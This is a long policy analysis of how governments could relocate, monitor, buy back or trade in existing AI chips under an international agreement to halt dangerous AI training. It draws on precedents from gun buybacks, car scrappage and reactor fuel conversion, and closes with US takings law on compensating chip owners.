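A high share might not be reassuring either, because the 17% still outstanding on day 100 would be about 9 million H100-equivalents out of a stock of 54 million.

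### Where would the servers go?

Relocated chips need power and cooling at their new site. An H100 server draws about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so moving a million H100s would require about 1,300 megawatts at the new sites, before cooling. That is more than five times the capacity of Google's Omaha data centre. The power the chips used before would be freed up in thousands of basements and server rooms, where it would be of little use. A ban on large training runs might free some space at the biggest sites if developers switched off the chips they had used for training.

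The data centre must also have enough power and cooling for the servers. The university's eight machines draw a little over 80 kilowatts and are air-cooled. In an older hall that supplies 20 kilowatts per rack, each rack could take one of them, or two if the operator limited their power slightly. A new hall built for liquid-cooled racks may have plenty of electricity but too little air cooling for eight old servers. The university would lose about $50,000 worth of computing, at the March 2026 rental price, for every two weeks its chips spent packed up or waiting for space.

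Some data can't go with the servers. The medical researchers who promised a hospital that patient records would stay on campus would have to renegotiate, get the basement licensed or stop the project. A neighbouring college that had only ever bought two servers could keep both, but the university couldn't keep two for the researchers and move the other six, because the draft forbids splitting a cluster to get below the limit.

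The draft allows different checks at sensitive sites, with more automation and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues mainly have military and intelligence data centres in mind, but a hospital could also argue for special treatment. They recognise that unequal treatment might look unfair and weaken the agreement. Each exception would also give a cheating government another place to hide chips. Barnett warns that states may refuse to include military data centres, and suggests that satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure and supply records could partly replace inspections there.

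### Could inspectors tell what old chips are doing?

Cameras and seals can show that nobody has removed a chip, but inspectors also have to know whether it is training a forbidden model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technological readiness of data centre inspections and continuous monitoring as high, meaning that there are no technical hurdles. It rates gathering chips in declared data centres as medium and tracking their location through secure hardware as low. These ratings do not account for politics or staffing.

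Staffing could be a serious constraint. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. The same arrangement at 100 data centres would take 200 people. Keeping both an American and a Chinese inspector at each site around the clock would take about 1,000, since each post needs about five people. That is more than three times as many inspectors as the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The draft would also require inspectors from both countries to give written approval for every training run above 10^22 FLOP. A site with 1,000 H100s can perform that many operations in under three hours, so researchers might need several approvals a day.

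A power meter outside the operator's control could help inspectors detect when a data centre is training a model. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, which uses less power. The cycle takes about a second and makes the building's power demand rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Running a finished model for many users doesn't produce this rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter clamped to a data centre's supply and wrote a program to follow the rhythm as it sped up or slowed down. In five-minute recordings, the program detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators weren't trying to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of recordings.

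A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording would still mean about three false alarms a day at every site, so inspectors would need to combine recordings. Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of hiding a training run. Only drastically varying the amount of work in each training step worked. This hid the run in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, this variation also increased the computing needed to reach the same training result by 93% to 267%.

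*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had been more pessimistic, judging that a hostile state's workloads would probably be hard to classify from power measurements. The new result is encouraging, but all the power data were simulated. The model also gives the main job 90% of the site's AI power, and a run on a tenth of the chips would presumably be harder to detect. Other work with a similar rhythm of power use can also cause false alarms. Measurements from real chips are starting to appear. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses current readings from an Nvidia H200, but a sensor on one chip gives a much clearer signal than a meter on a whole building.

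Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by restricting the network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Suppose each group is training a copy of a model with 100 billion parameters. After every step, it would have to send about 200 gigabytes of corrections to the other groups, which would take 27 minutes over a link of 1 gigabit per second. But sending users 100,000 tokens of text a second would need only about 3 megabits per second.

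But the limit wouldn't enforce the draft's training cap by itself. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 128 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three months without any outside connection. Inspectors would have to keep the chips in smaller groups or check what each group was doing. New training methods that exchange results less often would weaken the limit further, which is why the draft would restrict research on them.

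Inspectors could see more by attaching taps to the network cables and recording random samples of the data passing between servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes this as much more practical than tapping the connections between individual chips, which carry far more data and are harder to reach. The owner would want proof that the taps weren't being used to steal secrets, and the inspectors would want proof that nobody had altered the taps.

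Another option is to add a monitoring device to each server. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging one into a spare expansion slot, from which it might read the chips' memory, or using one in place of the network card. But Nvidia's confidential-computing feature, which protects customers' data, currently blocks outside devices from reading that memory. Scher and colleagues think old chips could get secure monitoring hardware within one to two years once the technology exists and authorities know where the chips are. Confinement could then end for chips with that hardware. Waiting for new chips with built-in monitoring would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that these would displace older chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work on the new ones.

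If none of these methods gave enough assurance, the draft would require owners to switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This is much easier to check, but owners would lose the use of very expensive hardware.

### Holdings kept below the limit

Owners could try to avoid confinement by keeping 16 chips at each of several sites. Ten such sites would have 160 H100s, which would reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days if they could work together over the internet without losing any speed. In practice, slow connections would slow the training, and the draft's memory limit is meant to make it harder. The draft also bans networking small holdings into a larger cluster and rotating chips between sites to defeat monitoring.

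Enforcing those bans would be difficult, because each site would look like one run by a lawful small owner. Barnett suggests a stricter memory limit, a lower limit on the number of chips, or asking internet providers to look for unusual data transfers. He concedes that a skilled operator might disguise the transfers and that a lower limit would make tracking more intrusive. Intelligence agencies could look for the operators directly.

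### Who gains control?

Scher and colleagues expect that concentrating chips in data centres would deter cheating, because a country is less likely to break the agreement if others could quickly disable its data centres. A country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over its clusters or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues also mention remote kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, though the draft agreement doesn't require them.

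But relocation could also help a government that decided to cheat. If the 100,000 H100s of 1,600 universities were in one building, they would be much easier to connect into a cluster, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in existence would give other countries less time to respond, and they rely on strong monitoring and a willingness to enforce the agreement. Spreading relocated servers over several sites, with slow links between them, would give inspectors more time to notice cheating.

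Confinement also gives the state power over who can use AI. Scher and colleagues answer the charge that their plan would enable authoritarianism by arguing that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater danger. They also propose narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. That argument will persuade readers who share their expectations about superintelligence. It is weaker for a university whose government can cut off its computing during a political dispute, and the safeguards would matter more there.

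Cloud-only access would mainly benefit the few companies that already own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Some of them, including Google, also develop their own AI models. Barnett warns that AI companies' growing political influence could block future restrictions, yet his advice to promote cloud access over sales to small buyers would probably bring the largest AI companies more customers. Regulators could limit what approved sites charge and forbid them to turn away lawful users. Universities could also run a site together. Sixteen universities with 64 H100s each would have 1,024 chips, just above the minimum the draft sets for chips to stay where they are.

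## What would a buyback or trade-in cost, and what would it achieve?

In late 2026 a government would probably have to pay about $37,000 to buy an H100 from a willing owner, or about $37 billion for a million. A buyback would achieve little as long as sellers could spend the money on new ungoverned chips. Trading old chips for ones with strong built-in controls would avoid that problem, but such chips are not on sale yet.

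### The lowest price an owner would accept

An owner won't sell to the government for less than a dealer would pay. Nor will an owner accept less than the chip could still earn. If new chips come with controls, an old one without them may also be worth something extra. So:

lowest acceptable price = the higher of (resale value, present value of remaining income) + premium for freedom from controls

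The present value adds up each year's income after running costs, and counts later years for less because money now is worth more than money later:

present value = sum over each year *t* of (rent − running costs) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a combined short-term and contract rent of $2.82 an hour for an H100. Suppose the owner rents the chip out 80% of the time, the rent falls by a quarter each year, and the chip works for four more years. Running costs stay at 38 cents an hour, and *r* is 10%.

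| Year | Rent per hour | Income after running costs | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.82 | $16,400 | $14,900 |
| 2 | $2.12 | $11,500 | $9,500 |
| 3 | $1.59 | $7,800 | $5,900 |
| 4 | $1.19 | $5,000 | $3,400 |
| Total | | $40,700 | $33,700 |

The weakest assumption is that rents will fall, since H100 rents rose during 2026. According to Asianet Newsable, a16z found that every chip model it tracked was renting for 9% to 143% more than a steady six-year decline would imply. The counterargument, from CITP Blog, is that a new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months and reduces what people will pay for older chips.

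Resale prices are lower than remaining income and less certain. *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, from the hardware-disposal firm HOBI, reports $15,000 to $20,000 for retired chips of the H100's class, while sellers were listing H100 cards at $25,000 to $35,000 in July. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (2026), a Russian article using Silicon Data's figures, says the H100 has lost less than half its original price in four years. A reasonable middle figure for resale value is $25,000.

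The premium for a chip without controls is close to zero in the United States today, because anyone can buy a new one. It would grow once governments required controls in new chips. Prices in China give some idea of how much buyers will pay when the law restricts which chips they can buy. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $3 million there, against $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States. Those buyers are paying to get round an export ban, and most owners would pay far less to avoid monitoring. The middle case below assumes a premium of 10%.

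| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale value | $15,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| Present value of remaining income | $11,700 | $33,700 | $52,100 |
| Premium (assumed) | None | 10% | 25% |
| Lowest acceptable price | $15,000 | $37,100 | $65,100 |
| For a million chips | $15 billion | $37 billion | $65 billion |

In the low case, rents return to their October 2025 level of $1.70 and then fall by 40% a year. In the high case, they stay at $2.82 for four years.

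The university with 64 H100s doesn't rent them out, so it should value them at what it would cost to replace them. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 to $4.50 an hour in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. If researchers need each chip half the time, owning it instead of renting one saves the university about $16,400 a year after running costs, the same as a commercial owner would earn from it in the first year. At the middle price, the university would want about $2.4 million for all eight servers.

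### From one chip to a million

The $37 billion figure is probably too low, because a government trying to buy a million H100s would push up the price. It would have to offer enough to persuade reluctant owners to sell as well as willing ones. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has sold only 4 to 5 million H100s and H200s, and a million is far more than buyers usually seek on the second-hand market. Compute Exchange (2026), which opened a marketplace for used AI chips in July, says it has received requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of chips.

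Many owners also can't sell at short notice because their chips are rented out under contract. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* reports that customers who signed fixed-price contracts in the past two years now pay less than the market rate. The owners of those chips might be more willing to sell because they earn less from them for now, but they would have to compensate the customers if they gave up the chips early.

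At the same price per H100-equivalent, buying the extrapolated stock of 54 million would cost about $2 trillion. No government is likely to spend that on chips it doesn't want anyone to use freely. A programme for small owners is more realistic. For example, buying 64 H100s from each of 1,600 universities would cost about $3.8 billion.

Scher and colleagues also see payments mainly as a way to reach small owners. They rate payments highly for finding small clusters at home, but consider them only somewhat useful for checking on another country, whatever the cluster's size. A government that hides its own chips won't hand them over for money.

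### How a buyback can fail

If the government pays the same for every chip, owners will bring in the worst ones first. A price that adjusts for speed can still have this problem. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100-equivalent, so at the middle price the government would offer more than $12,000 for it. Laurent puts refurbished A100s at about $7,800, so dealers could buy them and sell them to the government at a profit. The programme would fill up with six-year-old chips while owners kept their H100s. A better programme would base its prices on the market price of each model and require a test that the chip works. Compute Exchange already uses software to test the condition of used chips before a sale.

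The chips most likely to be misused are also the most expensive to buy. In September the Chinese price-reporting service SMM recorded a quote of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server, or about $58,000 per chip, although it warned that one quote doesn't establish a market price. A dealer willing to smuggle chips would need a much better offer than a university. If the government raised its price to compete with smugglers, it would also have to pay every honest seller more.

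Some of the surrendered chips would have left service soon anyway, so it is useful to measure the programme's cost per year of use prevented. At $37,100, a chip with four years left costs about $9,300 per year of use prevented. If half the chips would have been scrapped after one year, the average falls to two and a half years and the cost rises to about $14,800. Buying cheaper chips doesn't avoid the problem, because they usually have little useful life left.

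The most serious failure is that sellers replace the chips they give up. With its $2.4 million, the university could buy three B300 servers at the lowest American price. Their 24 chips would provide about 60 H100-equivalents, almost as much as the 64 it gave up. The new chips would be just as ungoverned as the old ones. Sellers could also buy more H100s through Compute Exchange.

This matters less once all new chips are governed. A seller could still buy another old chip second-hand, but the stock of old chips would no longer be growing. Each chip the government destroyed would then reduce the worldwide number of ungoverned chips, regardless of who held the rest.

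Owners may also wait for a better offer, since they keep earning income from the chip in the meantime. Suppose the government offers $37,100 this year and owners expect the same offer next year. In present value, an owner who waits collects $14,900 from a year's income and $33,700 from the later payment, which is $11,500 more than selling immediately. To remove the incentive to wait, the government would have to announce that its offer will fall to about $24,400 after a year, and owners would have to believe it.

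### What the American car scrappage scheme bought

In the summer of 2009 the US government paid drivers $3,500 or $4,500 towards a more efficient new car if they traded in an old one. Dealers had to destroy the old engine. The scheme, known as Cash for Clunkers, took in nearly 680,000 cars and cost about $2.85 billion in under two months.

*The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus* (2012), by the economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi, compared American cities that had many old cars eligible for the scheme with cities that had few. Sales rose more in the cities with many eligible cars, by about 370,000 cars nationwide in July and August. But sales in those cities then fell below normal, and by March 2010 almost the whole gain had disappeared. Most of the extra buyers had only brought a purchase forward by a few months.

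That is a poor result for a scheme meant to increase car sales, but a chip programme would have a different aim. The scheme permanently removed the old cars, many of which a second owner would otherwise have driven for years. Servers can also go to a second owner. If the university had planned to replace its H100s next year and sell them to a dealer, destroying them now would prevent the next owner's years of use as well as the university's final year. If it had planned to scrap them next year, destroying them now would prevent only that final year of use.

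The scheme also required drivers to have registered and insured the old car for the previous year, which stopped people from buying wrecks to trade in. This rule is worth copying, and a chip programme could do so by accepting only chips whose serial numbers were in the registry before anyone announced a payment.

### Gun buybacks in Australia and New Zealand

Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and pump-action shotguns after a mass shooting in 1996. Over the following year, it bought about 650,000 guns from their owners, estimated at around a fifth of all the guns in the country, for a little over A$300 million. The purchase had a lasting effect on what Australians owned mainly because owners could not lawfully replace a surrendered weapon with another of the same kind.

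But owners could still buy other kinds of guns, and many did. The gun researcher Philip Alpers estimated in 2013 that imports had brought the total number of guns back to its earlier level by 2012. Whether that counts as failure depends on whether the new guns are less dangerous than the old ones. Similarly, the result of a chip trade-in depends on how well the controls in the new chips work.

The criminologists Peter Reuter and Jenny Mouzos described the Australian programme in 2003 as "a massive buyback of low-risk guns", because it mostly collected rifles and shotguns that criminals seldom used. This problem should be easier to limit with chips, because a regulator can see from the model and the network equipment which servers would be most useful in a training cluster, whereas it can't tell which rifle someone will use in a crime.

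New Zealand held a similar buyback in 2019, after the Christchurch mosque shootings. The police published a price for each model and paid 95% of it for a nearly new gun, 70% for a used one and 25% for one in poor condition. They also paid gunsmiths to modify some weapons so that owners could lawfully keep them, much as technicians might fit monitoring hardware to an old server. By early 2020 owners had surrendered or modified about 61,000 guns and received about NZ$120 million in compensation. The auditor-general found that administering the scheme might cost NZ$35 million, nearly twice the budget. He couldn't say how well it had worked, because estimates of the number of banned guns ran from about 55,000 to more than 170,000, so the police may have collected anywhere from about a third of them to nearly all.

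### Canada's programme in 2026

Canada's current programme combines a ban with voluntary compensation. The government has outlawed about 2,500 types of firearm since May 2020 (Bronskill's *Feds say more than 22,000 firearms reported in first week* (2026)). Owners who wanted to be paid had to declare their guns between 19 January and 31 March 2026. Anyone who didn't take part must still dispose of the gun before an amnesty ends or risk prosecution (Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada opens the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program* (2026)).

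Owners declared about 68,700 guns over ten weeks, about a third of them (22,251) in the first week. The government had set aside almost C$250 million, which it expected to cover about 136,000 guns. CFJC Today's *Gun buyback tally of over 67,000 firearms falls well short* (2026) put the result at half the number officials had expected to be eligible. As with American gun registries, the estimate of eligible guns is uncertain. The Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, a gun owners' group, complains that it has risen from 136,000 to 151,000 to 155,000 (Wilson (2026), in *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP*).

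Businesses responded more strongly. In a first phase they surrendered over 12,000 guns for more than C$22 million, or about C$1,800 each (Public Safety Canada's *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program for businesses re-opens* (2026)). When the programme reopened to them for six weeks in the spring, they claimed compensation for more than 61,900 others, according to Public Safety Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026). Nobody has published how many banned guns Canadian businesses held in total, so the share covered by these claims is unknown. A shop with stock it can't legally sell has a strong reason to take the money, and cloud companies with chips they could no longer lawfully run would probably do the same.

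Some declared guns may never be handed over. The government told Parliament on 18 November that it would publish the results only when the programme ends, according to Gunn Reid's *Ottawa won't say what its gun buyback has cost or collected* in Rebel News, an outlet opposed to the programme. Five police forces and local or provincial governments had agreed to collect at most 12,836 guns, about a fifth of those declared outside Alberta and Saskatchewan. The federal police and mobile teams can collect others. A government disclosure lists C$58.4 million in payments to individuals, according to Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners*. At the average price paid to businesses, that would buy about 32,000 guns, but individuals' guns may have been cheaper or more expensive.

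Local opposition has visibly affected Canada's gun buyback. The Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* shows 15,600 guns declared in British Columbia and 7,334 in Alberta, though their populations are fairly similar. Western Standard's *Anti-gun advocates give Carney a failing grade* reports that about 8,600 declared guns remain with their owners in Alberta and Saskatchewan because provincial laws block the federal programme there. Some of those owners have tried to comply but can't. A chip buyback that depended on several governments could have the same problem.

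Canada has also given owners a reason to wait. In March the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban, and in June the government extended the amnesty until 90 days after the ruling, which it expects in 2027. Owners who hold on to their guns may get to keep them if the challenge succeeds, but they are taking a risk, because Public Safety Canada says the buyback is their only chance of compensation. Dhaliwal (2026), in *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?*, reports that the gun owners' group now accuses the government of abandoning its promises to pay. A government that expects a court case over chips should try to resolve it before setting the deadline for payments.

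Administration, meaning everything except compensation, accounts for about C$494 million of Canada's C$742.5 million budget, or nearly C$3,500 for each of the 142,000 guns declared, collected or destroyed. Its share should be much lower for chips because each chip is worth far more than a gun. Even if a chip cost as much to process as a Canadian gun, that would add less than a tenth to a price of $37,100.

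### When the replacement is the reward

The closest precedent for a chip trade-in is the conversion of research reactors. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied reactors in many countries with highly enriched uranium, some of it suitable for a bomb. Since 1978, an American programme has helped operators switch to low-enriched uranium, which isn't suitable for a bomb.

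Low-enriched fuel contains less of the isotope that sustains the reaction, so swapping the fuel alone would have weakened many reactors. Engineers developed a version that packed more uranium into the same space. This let most operators keep their reactor's core and continue their research with little loss of performance.

The United States also offered to take back used fuel, which solved an expensive storage problem for the operators. It stopped accepting highly enriched fuel in 1988 and resumed in 1996, using the offer to encourage conversion. A 1992 law allowed the United States to export highly enriched fuel only if no suitable low-enriched fuel existed and the operator had agreed to convert once one became available.

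More than 100 reactors have since converted or closed. That count overstates what the programme achieved, because some of the closed reactors were old and would have shut down anyway. In 2016 the US National Academies found that 74 civilian research reactors still used highly enriched uranium. They included several of the most powerful American reactors, because nobody had finished developing a suitable low-enriched fuel for them.

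A chip trade-in could copy all three parts of this arrangement: a replacement that does the same job, help with disposing of the old material, and a restriction on buying more of it. Performance should be less of an obstacle than it was for reactors, because a new governed chip would normally be faster than the H100 it replaced. But the replacement has to exist before owners can trade in their chips, and the reactor programme spent years developing fuel before most operators could convert.

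According to Forecasting AI Futures, no current project is building the most secure kind of governed chip, although start-ups are working on parts of the problem. A trade-in begun now could offer only chips with weaker safeguards, such as Nvidia's location software, which many H100s can already run. Fitting secure components to old servers might be quicker. Forecasting AI Futures cites an estimate that this could happen within two to four years if integration goes smoothly. A program could then pay owners to accept an upgrade and let them keep their chips.

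### Cash, credit, hosting or payment for scrap?

Scher and colleagues propose several kinds of payment. Governments could buy chips outright and put them in monitored facilities. Owners could instead keep control of their chips but house them there in return for cheap electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price. The table adds trade-in credit and uses the middle price.

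| Offer | Cost per H100 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | About $37,100 | The seller can buy another ungoverned chip |
| Trade-in credit | About $37,100 of credit | Needs governed chips that owners want |
| Free hosting | About $3,300 a year | Lasts only as long as the subsidy |
| Payment for a broken chip | Perhaps $1,000 (assumed) | Removes little working capacity |

Cash is simplest for the owner. A cash buyback would cost the government much less if it kept the chips running, as Scher and colleagues suggest, and rented them out for permitted work. In the middle case, it would recover $33,700 of the $37,100 spent on each chip. The net cost of a million chips would then be about $3.4 billion, plus whatever the government spent on moving and monitoring them. But the government would be running a large cloud business, and would lose money if rents fell faster than expected. Destroying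 the chips would give more certainty that nobody will misuse them, but it would cost about ten times as much.

Unlike cash, credit can't be spent on ungoverned hardware. It may need to be worth more than the cash offer, though, because an owner who dislikes the controls will value the new chip at less than its list price. The university would also want to know what the controls can do. Location reporting would hardly affect its research, but a chip that stops working unless its licence is regularly renewed could interrupt it.

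Free hosting is the cheapest way to bring working chips under supervision. Power, cooling and space for one H100 cost about $3,300 a year, or roughly $10,600 over four years in present value. Free hosting also gives owners less reason to hide their chips. If the government covered the $60,000 a year that confinement would cost the small company with 32 H100s, the company would gain from hiding them only if its yearly chance of being caught was below 0.2%, rather than 4.2%. Hosting is less useful to an owner like the university's medical group, whose patient records can't leave the campus.

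Payments for broken chips are meant to stop repair shops from restoring them for unmonitored use. If 0.8% of a million H100s needed replacing each year, as in the earlier repair example, buying them all at $1,000 each would cost only $8 million a year. The price has to be higher than what a repair shop would offer, but it can stay well below the value of a working chip, so nobody would gain by breaking one. An inspector would have to confirm that each chip was broken and see it destroyed.

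### Who would pay?

A government could pay from general taxation, on the grounds that everyone benefits from the security. Australia instead funded its gun buyback with a special tax, adding 0.2 percentage points to its health levy on income for one year. But most taxpayers have never owned an AI chip, and the largest payments might go to some of the world's richest companies. Limiting the programme to small owners would make it cheaper and easier to defend.

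Chipmakers might finance a trade-in themselves, because it would bring them orders. Nvidia's direct production costs are roughly a quarter of its data-centre revenue, so $1,000 of credit might cost it only about $250 if the customer would not otherwise have bought anything. When chips are scarce, as they were in 2026, the credit costs Nvidia the full $1,000, because another customer would have paid the list price. Nvidia would also benefit from having fewer used H100s competing with its new products, so a regulator should be cautious about letting it decide which chips to retire.

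A levy on new chips would spread the cost among the companies that buy the most. We extrapolate that about 34 million H100-equivalents will be added in 2026, so raising $37 billion in one year would take a levy of about $1,100 on each, or $2,700 on a Blackwell chip. That is 2–3% of the American price of a B300, including its share of the server. The levy would work against the programme by making governed chips slightly more expensive and old ones more attractive, but the increase is small compared with the price changes of the past year. If the levy applied only to American chips, Huawei would gain a small advantage abroad.

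The November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies may have created an opportunity to buy some chips cheaply. Freedom Bunker cites a Goldman Sachs specialist who says that an unusually large number of used B300 systems have gone on sale outside China since then, as operators in South-East Asia try to reduce their exposure. A government could buy these systems before smugglers do, without setting up a programme for every owner. It would need to have the money ready, because the specialist expects the surplus to be temporary.

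## Must governments compensate owners?

The US government could almost certainly make owners register their chips without paying them, and would almost certainly have to pay if it seized chips for its own use. The law is much less clear about orders to move chips, switch them off or destroy them. Judges have reached opposite results in very similar cases involving destruction.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". A government action that creates this duty to pay is called a taking. An owner who proves a taking normally gets money, and the policy goes ahead, so a chip owner's claim would be more likely to make a programme expensive than to stop it. Most large claims against the federal government go to the Court of Federal Claims, and appeals go to the Federal Circuit.

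### Taking property and restricting its use

Courts are strictest about compensation when a government physically takes or occupies something. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that a New York landlord was entitled to compensation because state law made her accept a cable-television box on her roof. The box's small size and cable's usefulness to the public did not change the result.

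In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to personal property, which means anything other than land and buildings. The Court said the government has to pay "when it takes your car, just as when it takes your home". A federal programme to stabilise raisin prices had required growers to hand over 47% of their crop one year and 30% the next. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them the value of the raisins, about $480,000, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. The Court ruled that the programme was a taking and cancelled the fine.

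Temporary access to property can also be a taking. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court found a taking in a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But it said ordinary health and safety inspections generally wouldn't be takings.

A rule that only restricts how people use their property is much less often a taking. Since *Penn Central* (1978), a case about a plan to build an office tower on top of a New York railway station, courts have weighed three factors: the rule's economic impact on the owner, how much it interferes with the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Owners rarely win under this test. *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) made an exception for rules that deprive land of all economic use.

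Personal property seems to get less protection from such restrictions. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court let the government ban sales of artefacts containing eagle feathers, even those that dealers had acquired lawfully before the ban. The dealers could still keep them, give them away or leave them in a will. The Court remarked in *Lucas* that owners of personal property should expect that a new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only productive use is sale. The owner of an H100 can earn money by computing with it, and so could argue that the remark doesn't apply.

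### Bump stocks and magazines

The closest cases to a chip ban are about bump stocks, attachments that use a rifle's recoil to make it fire almost as fast as a machine gun. Congress banned private possession of machine guns in 1986, except for those that people already lawfully owned. In 2018, after a gunman used bump stocks in a massacre in Las Vegas, the federal firearms agency, ATF, issued a rule classifying them as machine guns. Owners had 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, although ATF had said in several earlier letters that such devices were legal.

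A group of owners destroyed nearly 75,000 bump stocks and sued for compensation. Judge Loren Smith of the Court of Federal Claims dismissed their case in 2019. He sympathised with the owners but held that the government could take dangerous property without paying (ruling reproduced in *Appendix*, 2022). He relied on the police power, a government's general authority to protect public health and safety.

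In *McCutchen v. United States* (FindLaw), the Federal Circuit agreed in 2021 that bump-stock owners had no claim, but for a narrower reason. The ban on machine guns was older than the bump stocks. If ATF was right that the ban covered them, which the owners accepted for the purposes of the case, nobody had ever had a right to keep one. The judges declined to decide whether the police power excuses the government from paying, but they noted a difficulty with that argument. The Constitution requires payment when the government takes property for a public use, and the Supreme Court has said that "public use" has the same scope as the police power. If the government owed nothing for takings under the police power, it is hard to see when it would ever have to pay.

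The Supreme Court removed the basis for that decision in 2024 by ruling, in *Garland v. Cargill*, that bump stocks are not machine guns. Smith then reopened his case. Smith (2025) held in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. The United States* that an order to destroy or surrender property can be a physical taking even if no official touches it. The Hornes, after all, had faced only a demand backed by fines. A year later, in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. The United States*, Smith (2026) allowed a similar claim by the manufacturer Slide Fire, which says it destroyed more than 85,000 bump stocks. He also let the company seek the cost of destroying them, because the rule was unlawful and it had saved the government that expense.

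Both rulings only let the claims proceed, and they come from the same trial judge. The property-law blog inversecondemnation (2026) notes that he rejected the government's argument about physical takings in 2026 mostly because he had already done so in the earlier phase. The government had also withdrawn its police-power argument, which it would probably make again in a case about chips.

A different appeals court has sided with the government. In *Maryland Shall Issue, Inc. v. Hogan* (2020), summarised by Justia, a gun-rights group challenged Maryland's ban on bump stocks and similar devices. Two of the three judges found no taking, in an opinion by Judge Thacker. Their main reason, quoted in the group's own account, *Court Uphold's MD's Taking of Rapid Fire Trigger Activators*, was that owners did not have to give the devices to the government or a third party. The law had merely made them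 "worthless" in Maryland, as Courthouse News puts it. Judge Julius Richardson dissented, objecting that Maryland "requires owners to physically dispossess themselves — or face imprisonment", according to Courthouse News.

Under the majority's view, a state that collected bump stocks would owe their owners money but one that ordered owners to smash them would not, even though owners lose the same thing in both cases. Maryland's *Brief in Opposition* (2021) argued that *Horne* had not created a new category of takings for bans on possession, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

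California's ban on gun magazines that hold more than ten rounds gave owners more choices, since they could sell the magazines to a dealer, take them out of the state, alter them permanently or hand them in. In *Duncan v. Bonta* (2021), a federal appeals court upheld the ban by seven votes to four and found no taking. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2022 because of a new ruling on gun rights, so the decision is a weak precedent on compensation. The appeals court upheld the ban again in 2025, however.

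### Registration

The government would not owe the university compensation for requiring it to register its 64 H100s, because the university could still use and sell them. This point is about as settled as any in takings law. The university could object to the cost of reporting, but governments impose similar costs on owners of cars and aircraft without compensating them. Reporting would also cost only about $3,000 a year, while the chips might sell for $1.6 million second-hand. Fear that the government will later use the registry to seize the chips wouldn't change the result, because a court would judge the seizure when it happened.

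### Relocation with remote access

If the government ordered the university to send its servers to an approved data centre, the university could argue that it had lost possession of them, as the raisin growers lost their raisins. The growers still had a right to any money left over after the government sold the raisins and deducted its expenses, but the Supreme Court said this didn't prevent a taking.

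The government would answer that it had become the owner of the raisins and sold them as it liked. The university would still own its servers, use them every day and be able to sell them. Governments also make companies store explosives in approved buildings without buying the explosives.

No court appears to have decided a case like this. The result would probably depend on how much control the university kept. If it could choose among several sites and move its servers between them, a court would be more likely to treat the order as a restriction on use. Under *Penn Central*, the university would struggle to show a severe loss while its researchers could still log in. If the government picked the site, could switch the servers off and refused to return them, the case would look much more like *Horne*.

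Licensing the university's basement avoids this problem, but a camera or network monitor that the government owned and permanently installed there might be a taking, because it would resemble the cable box in *Loretto*. The Court suggested in that case that it might have ruled differently if the law had made landlords provide the equipment themselves, since they would then own it. A regulator could therefore require the university to buy and install an approved monitor. Even if a court found a taking, the compensation might be small. New York's cable commission had set the normal payment to landlords at $1.

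### An order to stop using the chips

The US government has a useful precedent for ordering chips switched off without compensating their owners. In 1942 it ordered many American gold mines to close to free miners and equipment for work more important to the war. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the government owed the mine owners nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines.

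The university could reply that this was a temporary wartime order, and that the gold was still in the ground afterwards. But a chip left unused for four years loses most of its value. If the university could neither run its H100s nor sell them to anyone who could, it would argue that it had lost all their economic use, as in *Lucas*. Smith noted that the Federal Circuit has occasionally applied the *Lucas* rule to personal property, and was willing to extend it to Slide Fire's patents.

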